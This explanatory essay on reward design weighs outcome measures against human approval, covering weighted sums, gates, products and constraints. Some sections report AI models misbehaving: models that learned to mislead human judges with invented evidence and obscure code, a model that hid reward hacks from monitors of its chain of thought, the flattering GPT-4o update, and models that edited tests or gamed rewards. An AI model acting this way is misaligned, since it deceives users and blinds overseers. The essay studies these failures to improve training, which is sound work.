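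The judges worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the judges in both versions of the reading task and for 90% in programming, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about open-access journals, its argument for the wrong answer included made-up economic statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree.

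The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own few tests, which these programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% and was clear enough for judges to find the mistake.

The reading results are better evidence about approval than the programming results. The programming reward was a very lax outcome measure that happened to resemble how people judge code, so it is less surprising that the model gamed it. Tight time limits probably made the judges easier to fool in both tasks. When the team used the same training method to reward true correctness, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often, so the method itself did not cause the problem.

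The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Newer models are much better at these tasks but also more persuasive, so the effect today could be smaller or larger. The study still shows that ordinary training on human preferences can produce misleading answers even when developers don't intend it.

The study also casts doubt on one way of catching flawed programs. An existing technique that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on the programs in this study.

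### Penalties that teach concealment

What a model leaves out can also mislead a judge. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only while the model has no incentive to keep its misbehaviour out of that reasoning.

Google removed that safeguard by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

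During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

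The cause is fairly clear, since a model that takes a shortcut may avoid the penalty if it doesn't mention the shortcut. Training then favours leaving shortcuts unmentioned, whether or not it makes them less common. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is only one pair of runs, and even at the end the model still mentioned most of its hacks. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

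When human judges penalise the misbehaviour they notice, they give the model an incentive to misbehave in ways they miss. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out that training makes a misrepresentation less likely if a rater catches it and more likely if the rater misses it. Rating a fixed set of outputs in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the reward model trained on those ratings has blind spots of its own.

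Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakes similar to Google's ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning). It warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may push a model towards kinds they are more likely to miss.

### Good work that people reject

Approval produces false rejections as well as false acceptances, sometimes because the truth is unwelcome. A café owner may well give one star to a chatbot that usefully warns her that her savings will run out in May, and will probably give five to one that praises her business plan. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much.

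In other cases the judge can't tell that the work is good. Judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes to check an argument about a passage that most people would need about fifteen minutes to read. The programming judges had more time and could run the code, but they still seem to have rejected many correct programs.

The study's figures give a rough idea of how many correct programs the judges rejected. Before training, the judges were wrong about 31.3% of all programs but accepted only 29.6% of the incorrect ones. The overall error rate is an average across correct and incorrect programs, so they must have rejected more than 31.3% of the correct ones. This is an estimate, because the team measured the 29.6% only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. METR's maintainers may also have wrongly rejected some of the already merged patches.

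Human approval may not rise when a model improves. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the model got more answers right, but approval barely rose or even fell. Part of the explanation may be that the judges rejected correct answers. The model had also become less convincing when it was wrong, which would rightly lower approval. The overall approval rate does not separate these two effects.

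Experts can also reject good work because it is unfamiliar. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone farther from the edge of the board than convention recommended, and one commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a person choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game and later the match.

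AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on who won. If the reward had been the commentators' immediate reaction, training would have discouraged moves like this one. The commentators admired it later, once they had seen how the game developed, so the timing of approval matters here as well.

Designers should not ignore experts when a system does something strange. In the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant reply at move 78, and AlphaGo responded with a series of moves that also baffled the commentators. Those moves were blunders, and AlphaGo lost. The commentators' first reactions were much the same in both games, and only the rest of each game showed which strange moves were good.

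## Adding the two signals or choosing one by task

The simplest way to use both signals is to add them. The designer scores each result on the outcome measure (*O*) and on approval (*A*), both from 0 to 1, and picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = w\,O + (1-w)\,A$$

Adding the two signals, each multiplied by a weight, gives a *weighted sum*, in which a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on the other. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of training methods, treats weighted sums as the general way to combine several aims into one reward. The developers of the language model Kimi k1.5, for example, used checkers and reward models, then added a length-based reward with its own explicit weight.

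The main alternative is to avoid adding altogether and use a different signal for each kind of task.

### The weight as an exchange rate

Suppose a tutoring app could teach a topic in three ways, with these results:

| Outcome | Lessons | *O* | *A* | Reward at *w* = 0.5 | Reward at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Weeks of drill | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Q | Some drill, some projects | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
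| R | Projects that the pupil chooses | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

With equal weights, Q ranks first and the other two tie. When *w* is 0.7, the order is P, Q, R. Q ranks first only if *w* is between about 0.43 and 0.57, so a fairly small change in the weight can turn a balanced app into one that drills.

The weight sets an exchange rate between the exam score and the pupil's rating. At 0.5, a gain of 0.1 in the exam score is worth a gain of 0.1 in the rating. At 0.7, it is worth about 0.23. Few designers could explain why one of these rates is better than the other, but a weighted sum requires them to choose one and apply it everywhere, whether a pupil is about to fail or comfortably ahead.

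Some preferences can't be expressed as a weight. If Q scored 0.5 on both signals, no value of *w* would put it first, because either P or R always scores at least 0.55. A designer who preferred Q would need a different kind of rule, such as multiplying the scores or setting a minimum for each.

The tie between P and R also matters in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that with equal weights, a response that scores 1 and 0 on two objectives gets the same total as one that scores 0 and 1. The algorithm receives only the total, so it reinforces both responses equally, even though they may have nothing in common.

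### Weights that shift unnoticed

The tutoring example assumes that both signals run from 0 to 1. A checker's score usually does, but a reward model's scores can span a much wider range. That wider range is a problem here, although the scores' lack of a fixed zero is not.

Suppose a designer gives test results and approval a weight of 0.5 each, and a coding model writes eight responses, four of which pass the tests. The outcome scores then have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5. If the reward model's scores for the same responses have a standard deviation of 4, approval contributes eight times as much variation to the total, which reduces the effective weight of the tests to about 0.11.

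Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much influence each signal has under Group Relative Policy Optimization. The quantity that matters is a response's *advantage*, which is how far it scores above or below its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In large groups, if the signals are uncorrelated, the correlation between a signal and the advantage is:

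$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

Here *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of signal *i*, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the total. For two signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are about 0.20 and 0.98. The first signal would have almost no effect on training, even though the designer gave both the same weight.

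The team saw this happen when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the plain sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. The readability score varied more, so it dominated. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it produced a simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

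The remedy is to normalise each signal before adding them, by subtracting its group average and dividing by its standard deviation. Two uncorrelated signals then each have a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage. With this change, the same model's translations beat the untrained version's 68.8% of the time, as judged by an AI, compared with 35.6% for the plain sum. The plain sum was less harmful for the other two models the team trained on Japanese, whose translations still beat the untrained versions' more than half the time.

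*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in synthetic speech. The score for audio quality varied more than the score for similarity to the speaker's voice, and it had more influence on training until the developers normalised both.

Normalising discards information about how large the differences were. If raters find eight responses almost equally good, normalising scales up their trivial preferences until they count as much as the difference between code that works and code that doesn't.

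It also can't fix a shift that happens from one prompt to the next. If all eight responses fail the tests, only approval still varies between them, so unless *w* is 1, training reinforces whichever wrong answer people like best. This will happen most often on hard problems, where a model rarely succeeds and people are least able to spot its mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

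### Why training raises the cheaper signal

Even with the scales matched, one signal is usually easier to raise than the other. Suppose one small change to the tutoring app's model would raise its outcome score by 0.02, and another change of the same size would raise its approval score by 0.10. At *w* = 0.7, the first change adds 0.014 to the reward and the second adds 0.030. Training therefore moves mainly towards approval, although the designer weighted outcomes more than twice as heavily. Outcomes would add more to the reward only if *w* were above 0.83. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible because a model can learn to praise a pupil much faster than it can learn to teach fractions.

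Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia measured this effect in *GDPO* (2026). They trained models on competition mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Neither reward is approval, but the length reward is much easier to satisfy, so the experiment is a fair test of what happens when one signal is easier to satisfy than the other. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness initially fell.

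The team then tried to protect correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the share of responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. That share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. A designer who tried only 0.75 and 0.5 could easily have concluded that the weight didn't matter.

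With equal weights and the standard algorithm, the same model's accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2%, while the share of its responses over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1%. Accuracy held steady or improved on the four easier test sets, so training reduced accuracy only where the model most needed to reason at length.

A length reward has a maximum. Once nearly every response is short enough, the model being trained can increase its reward only by getting more answers right. The Bradley–Terry model puts no upper bound on a reward model's score, so the easy gains from approval may never run out. By the time they slow down, the model being trained may have drifted well into producing responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

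Wang and colleagues propose lowering a signal's weight as it nears its maximum:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight that the designer chose for signal *k*, and *s<sub>k</sub>* is the signal's average score on a scale from its minimum (0) to its maximum (1). The exponent *γ* sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, if approval averages 0.9, outcomes average 0.4, the chosen weights are equal and *γ* is 1, the new weights for approval and outcomes are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.6, so outcomes count six times as much as approval.

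In mathematics training with rewards for correctness, length and sometimes format, this method improved correctness over the Nvidia team's method in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME problems. Each comparison used a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise. This method also needs a known maximum for every signal, and a designer would have to invent one for a reward model.

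A more basic difficulty is that a low score doesn't always mean the model can improve. If a third of the tests for a coding task reject every honest solution, the outcome score will never get near its maximum. The method will keep a high weight on those tests, and the only way left to score higher is to cheat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a combined reward is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was then the model behind ChatGPT for most users. OpenAI published its account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

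OpenAI trains its chat models on many reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights both shape the final model.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

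Adding a second signal to a reward can reduce the primary signal's correlation with the advantage, even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. For example, if the primary signal provides all of the variation in a reward and a developer adds an uncorrelated signal with the same spread, that correlation falls from 1 to 0.71.

Before the launch, the new model went through several kinds of review:

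- Automated evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. None of those that could decide a launch specifically measured sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them).
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

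OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's negative impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good metrics. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

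The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. If training on users' ratings makes a model better at winning good ratings, a test based on those ratings will show an improvement. The testers' doubts were also a measure of human approval, but they came from people who had spent longer with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave. Their doubts were more informative than the A/B tests, but the launch decision gave them less weight.

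The incident is limited evidence about mixing outcomes with approval because OpenAI did not disclose the weights or explain what its primary signal measured. That signal may itself have been a reward model trained on human preferences, in which case one kind of approval weakened the influence of another. OpenAI also considers its explanation an early assessment and thinks memory may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

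OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned the launch process rather than the reward. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

### Using a different signal for each task

A designer can avoid setting an exchange rate within a response by *routing*, which means choosing the signal according to the prompt. If a request has a checkable answer, such as a maths problem, a rule scores the response. If not, a reward model does:

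$$\text{reward}(x,y) = \begin{cases} v(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ is checkable} \\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Choosing one signal by task avoids the problem of scale, because the algorithm compares responses only with others to the same prompt, which all have the same kind of score. It also prevents a charming explanation from making up for a wrong answer to a maths problem.

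Routing still weights the two signals implicitly, because all the prompts update the same model and the proportion of maths problems to open-ended requests affects how it turns out. Many requests also don't fit neatly into either group. If a parent asks for an explanation of long division that a nine-year-old can follow, a program can check the arithmetic but not whether the child would understand it. Using only one signal would leave either the arithmetic or the clarity of the explanation unscored.

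Because models trained on mathematics converse poorly, Bhaskar and colleagues had models write out their reasoning on everyday requests and scored the final responses with a reward model. These models beat the mathematics-trained ones by 10 to 25 points on average across tests of chat and creative writing. AI judges score the chat tests, so the gains there are direct evidence that the responses were more appealing but only indirect evidence that they were more useful.

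DeepSeek combined routing with staged training. It first built a model called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, which covers the company's September 2025 paper in *Nature*, the model earned rewards for solving maths and coding problems correctly and for following a format that put its reasoning before the answer.

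This worked well on problems with definite answers. Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told the magazine that such problems suit the method better than human preferences, which are subjective. But R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same response, which made its reasoning hard to follow. The reward did not discourage this, since a mixed-language response with the right answer still scored 1. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, noted that training also reinforces every dead end on the way to a correct answer.

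For R1 itself, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards in the first round of reinforcement learning, adding one for keeping to a single language. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, DeepSeek then trained the model on example responses to consolidate its reasoning and restore its general abilities, and introduced preference rewards in the last round of reinforcement learning.

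The survey gives two reasons for leaving preference rewards until last. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of large-scale reasoning training because a model optimised that heavily would probably exploit them. The survey also describes newly learned reasoning as fragile, and says preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier rounds had made it secure.

The first reason fits the overoptimisation experiments, in which training on a learned reward helped at first and did harm only later. Introducing that reward late is one way to get the early benefit without the later harm, provided developers stop in time. The second reason is more of a judgement. Testing it would mean training the same model with the rounds in a different order, which is expensive at this scale. Other developers have also used the two signals at different stages of training. *A First-Principles Derivation of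 LLM Policy Optimization* lists QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as one that combined checkers for maths and code with reward models in this way.

### Rewarding resemblance to human work

Routing leaves a maths solution or a bug fix with no score for quality beyond correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, July 2026) adds one without collecting human preferences. The method trains two models together. One does the task, and the other, called the *discriminator*, learns to tell the first model's output from examples of human work. The reward is the checker's score (1 or 0) multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced the work, so an incorrect response earns nothing even if it looks human.

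The team tested the method, which they call VARL, on three tasks:

| Task | Result before VARL | Result after VARL | What happened with the checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in short Python programs | 50% correct | 65% correct, with small edits like a person's | Similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch |
| Writing stories | Preferred to human stories 2% of the time | Preferred 22% of the time | A slightly higher win rate, but more than half the stories had an ominous tone |
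| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with tests that the model can edit | 20% truly solved | 60% truly solved, with about 1% cheating | The model gave up on the arithmetic and edited the tests |

The bug-fixing result is the most useful for a designer who worries about readable code. Every model had instructions not to rewrite everything from scratch, but the one trained on tests alone still did. VARL produced edits about the same size as human edits without losing accuracy. Rewarding only the discriminator's score also kept the edits small but did not make the programs more correct.

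The labels "checker" and "human" fit the other two tasks only loosely. Stories have no correct answer, so the team replaced the checker with an AI judge's preference, and that experiment therefore combines approval with resemblance. In Countdown, the examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini model instead of people, and a tenth of them cheated. Under VARL, cheating still became more common around the thirtieth training step, but then almost disappeared. The team attributes the drop to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating as the model's own work once it was common.

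Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them made little difference for bug fixes, but in Countdown the model could still earn a positive reward from solutions that cheated.

An ideal discriminator gives a piece of work this score:

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

Here *ρ* is how often people produce work of that kind, and *π* is how often the model does. About 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone. If 50% of the model's stories do, and the discriminator's score depends only on tone, an ominous story scores about 0.17. If the model's share falls to 10%, the score rises to 0.5, and changing the tone further gains nothing. A reward model, by contrast, usually stays fixed during training. If it gives ominous stories a high score, it will keep doing so even when every story the model writes is ominous.

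Resemblance also differs from approval because the discriminator estimates whether a person would have written something, not whether a person likes it. People produce plenty of work that nobody likes, so a discriminator trained on ordinary programmers' code will reward their bad habits along with their good ones. People also like plenty of things they could not have produced. A discriminator trained on human Go games would have given a low score to AlphaGo's move 37, which people came to admire but would almost never have played.

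In practice, the two signals are not fully separate, because someone has to choose the examples. For the story task, Damani and colleagues used Reddit stories that readers had scored highly. Those readers' approval helped set the standard, although none of them judged the model's stories.

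## Rules that require both signals

A *conjunctive rule* gives a high reward only when both signals are good, which limits how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A weighted sum does not have this requirement, so with equal weights, the tutoring app's weeks of drill (P) and its pupil-chosen projects (R) both scored 0.55, almost as much as the balanced course (Q).

The table applies six such rules to the same three outcomes. Wherever a rule needs a cut-off, it is 0.5.

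| Rule | Reward | P (*O* = 0.9, *A* = 0.2) | Q (*O* = 0.6, *A* = 0.6) | R (*O* = 0.2, *A* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Half of *O*, plus half of *A* if *O* is at least 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Product | *O* × *A* | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Geometric mean | √(*O* × *A*) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | The lower of *O* and *A* | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Floor | *O*, provided *A* is at least 0.5 | Not allowed | 0.60 | 0.20 |
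| Priority ordering | Compare *O* up to 0.5, then break ties by *A* | Second | First | Third |

Q comes first in every row, but it also comes first under equal weights. If Q scored only 0.5 on both signals, no weighted sum could put it first, but every rule in the table except the gate still would.

### Gates

A gate counts approval only if the work passes the outcome measure. If a checker returns *v* = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and approval *A* runs from 0 to 1, a common form is:

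$$\text{reward} = v + v\,A$$

Failed work scores 0 however much people like it, and passing work scores between 1 and 2, depending on approval. When every response in a group passes, approval can still separate the better ones.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gate like this to train a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The second signal was a reward model's score for the reasoning the coding model wrote before its code, and it counted only if the code passed every test. The coding model's average across several coding benchmarks rose from 50.4 to 58.5, compared with 54.9 when the reward left out the reasoning score.

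A gate can also work when changing the weights does not. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that lowering the weight on short responses did little to protect correctness, so they gave the length reward only to correct answers. This raised post-training accuracy on AIME problems from 50.2% to 53.3% with the standard algorithm, and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own, which normalises each reward separately. Only the 57.7% exceeds the model's score before training, which was 55.4%. But more responses ran over the length limit, and with the team's own algorithm the share rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

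*What Broke & Why* describes a similar fix for a small search agent, whose original reward was a weighted sum of correctness and good habits, such as grounding answers in sources and avoiding needless searches. Around step 1,000 of training, the agent had learned these habits and was earning a reward of about 0.50, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The book's solution was a smooth gate, which multiplies the score for habits by *F* × *σ*(*F*), where *F* measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 when *F* is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect one. According to the book, the gaming then stopped. But in a later comparison, an agent without the gate did worse without collapsing, so the gate may not have been essential. A smooth gate is useful because it gives nearly correct answers some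 credit for good habits. The book argues that smoothness also keeps the reward differentiable, but this matters little for an algorithm that uses only the scores.

A gate's main weakness is that it works in only one direction. Code that rigs its tests still earns 1, and a persuasive explanation can earn it most of the other point. A second gate for approval would block rigged code that reviewers recognise, but a mistaken judgement could then block good work. For example, *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) describes a filter that discarded a correct answer about an image because the reasoning scored badly on locating the relevant objects.

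### Products and minima

When the reward is the product of the two signals, the value of improving one depends on the level of the other. For P, raising approval by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising the exam score by 0.1 adds only 0.02. For R, these figures are reversed. A product therefore gives more reward for improving the lower signal, without a fixed exchange rate between the two.

The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks individual outcomes in the same order. But training maximises an average over many outcomes, and the two rules can rank averages differently. Suppose an erratic version of the app scores 1 on both signals for half its pupils and 0 on both for the rest, while a steady version scores 0.6 on both for everyone. The erratic version averages 0.50 under either rule, so it beats the steady version under the product, where the steady version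 averages 0.36, but loses under the geometric mean, where the steady version averages 0.60.

The minimum is stricter than either. For P, a higher exam score adds nothing to the reward until approval exceeds 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on the weaker signal, which is useful if that signal is right and can improve. If raters have unfairly marked down good lessons, the reward is their low score, and the exam results have no effect.

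All three rules also need suitable scales. If a reward model scored every response between −20 and −10, the minimum would always be the reward model's score and the checker would have no effect. With a product, two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so work that does badly on both signals could earn a high reward.

Errors also build up as the number of factors grows. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) discusses rewards that combine a learned model's scores for each step of a mathematical solution. If a correct solution has 20 steps and each scores 0.95, the product is 0.36. The paper reports that many correct solutions had low products on harder problem sets. If the reward is the minimum score instead, a single unfairly low step score gives the whole solution a low reward.

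One way to soften a product is to keep every factor above zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) penalises faults in a model's reasoning by multiplying terms of the form 1 − *λr*, where *r* is the share of steps with a particular fault and *λ* is less than 1. With *λ* at 0.5, a solution with the fault in every step loses half its reward instead of all of it.

### Adding log-probabilities

A reward model's score has no natural zero, so it needs converting before it can go into a product. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a conversion from a definition of "good". They count a response as good on some property if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference might be "I can't answer that." Under the Bradley–Terry model:

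$$P(\text{good} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)$$

Here *b*(*x*) is the reference response's score. Subtracting it, which the paper calls centring, removes the arbitrary zero.

The next step is to find the reward that makes a model write good responses while otherwise staying like the original. That target takes the original model's probability for each response and multiplies it by the probability that the response is good:

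$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$$

If training maximises a reward *u* with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, and does so perfectly, a standard result gives the final model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}$$

When *β* is 1, the two expressions match if *u* is the log probability that the response is good. The right reward for one property is therefore log *σ*(*r* − *b*), the log-sigmoid of the centred score. Other values of *β* strengthen or weaken the preference for good responses.

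With several properties, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\text{good on all}) = \log \prod_i P(\text{good on } i) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - b_i(x)\big)$$

The independence assumption applies to one fixed response at a time. Helpful responses may be more or less harmful than others, but for any given response, learning that a judge found it helpful must not change the probability that a judge finds it harmless. A reviewer who sees that code has passed its tests before deciding whether to approve it would probably violate this assumption. If a response has a 0.6 chance of being good on each of two properties, independence implies a 0.36 chance of both, but without independence the chance could be anywhere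 from 0.2 to 0.6.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the conversion with two responses. The first has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties. The second has a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. Each response's raw Bradley–Terry scores, measured from the reference, add up to about 4.39, so the two responses tie under a plain sum. Their probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and about 0.45, so with *β* at 1, the log-sigmoid reward favours the first response by a factor of about 1.8.

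The conversion also limits how much a response can gain from one very high score. Raising a response's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its probability by about 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the log-sigmoid. A reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, so the large change under the raw score may reflect only noise.

If the tutoring app's scores are probabilities of being good, P and R each get −1.71 and Q gets −1.02. These are the logarithms of the products in the table, so the order is the same. A checker's score of 0 needs adjusting because its logarithm is minus infinity. The designer could treat a fail as, for example, a 5% chance of being good, which would also allow for tests that reject correct work.

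The team tested the log-sigmoid sum by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both properties. The team compared the method with a weighted sum that used the best of nine weights. The log-sigmoid sum won more often at every level of drift from the original model, and its responses had more balanced scores.

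Low drift left little chance to game the reward models, so the team attributes the advantage at low drift mainly to requiring both properties. As drift increased, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened. The experiment is suggestive for designers who combine tests with approval, but both of its signals were forms of approval. The larger reward model also learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have missed some of their mistakes.

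A related rule adds up exponential penalties:

$$\text{reward} = -e^{-O} - e^{-A}$$

This rule is *loss-averse*, meaning that a fall in a score lowers the combined score by more than an equal rise increases it, and the penalty grows faster as the score drops. P and R each get −1.23, and Q gets −1.10. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is softer than a product because a zero on one signal does not act as a veto. An outcome that scores 1 and 0 gets −1.37, which is better than the −1.48 for an outcome that scores 0.3 on both. A product would reverse that ranking.

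The scale makes a large difference. If both scores ran from 0 to 10, the same two outcomes would get −1.00 and −0.10, and the balanced one would win easily. Scores far below zero bring very large penalties. A score of −5 gets about −148, compared with about −5 under the log-sigmoid. A designer still has to choose each signal's zero point and scale, which is no easier than choosing weights.

### Floors and priorities

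A designer may find it easier to set a minimum acceptable level for approval than to say how much approval is worth. *Constrained optimisation* maximises one signal while keeping the other above a floor, *θ*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_O(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_A(\pi) \ge \theta$$

*J<sub>O</sub>* and *J<sub>A</sub>* are the policy's average outcome and approval scores. The usual way to maximize *J<sub>O</sub>* while keeping *J<sub>A</sub>* at or above a floor is to use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on approval that training adjusts. The weight rises while average approval is below the floor and falls once approval is above it. In effect, the algorithm maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores and finds the weight needed to meet the floor the designer chose.

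Because the floor applies to an average, some people can still get poor results. With a floor of 0.5 on approval, the tutoring app does best by giving a quarter of its pupils the drill, which they dislike, and the rest the balanced course. Average approval is then exactly 0.5, which meets the floor, and the average exam score is 0.675, compared with 0.6 if everyone takes the balanced course.

In an early study of this approach for language models, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model that was already old, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply resembled the human one, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The team treated an average of other text measures as the true quality.

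Quality improved as each reward rose to a point, then declined. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of stopping points differed from the pair the team found by studying each reward separately. The most effective method held both rewards at these points while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Setting only a minimum for each reward worked nearly as well, but the intent score kept rising past its useful range, which may explain the difference. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

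But finding those points requires some access to the true quality, which a proxy is meant to replace. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the approach as a baseline, with a learned reward model in place of the simpler scores, and still needed a separate "gold" model to find where the reward stopped being useful.

A *priority ordering* compares outcomes first and uses approval only to break ties. Exact ties are rare when scores are continuous, so a more practical version sets a threshold and treats every outcome above it as equally good. The choice of threshold can change which option wins. At 0.5, P and Q both qualify and Q wins on approval, but at 0.7 only P qualifies, so P wins.

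A checker's pass or fail provides a natural threshold. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, sort a model's responses into passes and fails, then rank each group by a reward model's score:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the response passes} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each group, and *α* and *β* set how much that score can change the reward. (This *β* is unrelated to the Kullback–Leibler penalty.) If both are 0.1, the reward is between −0.1 and 0.1 for a fail and between 0.9 and 1.1 for a pass. Every pass gets a higher reward than every fail as long as *α* + *β* is less than 1.

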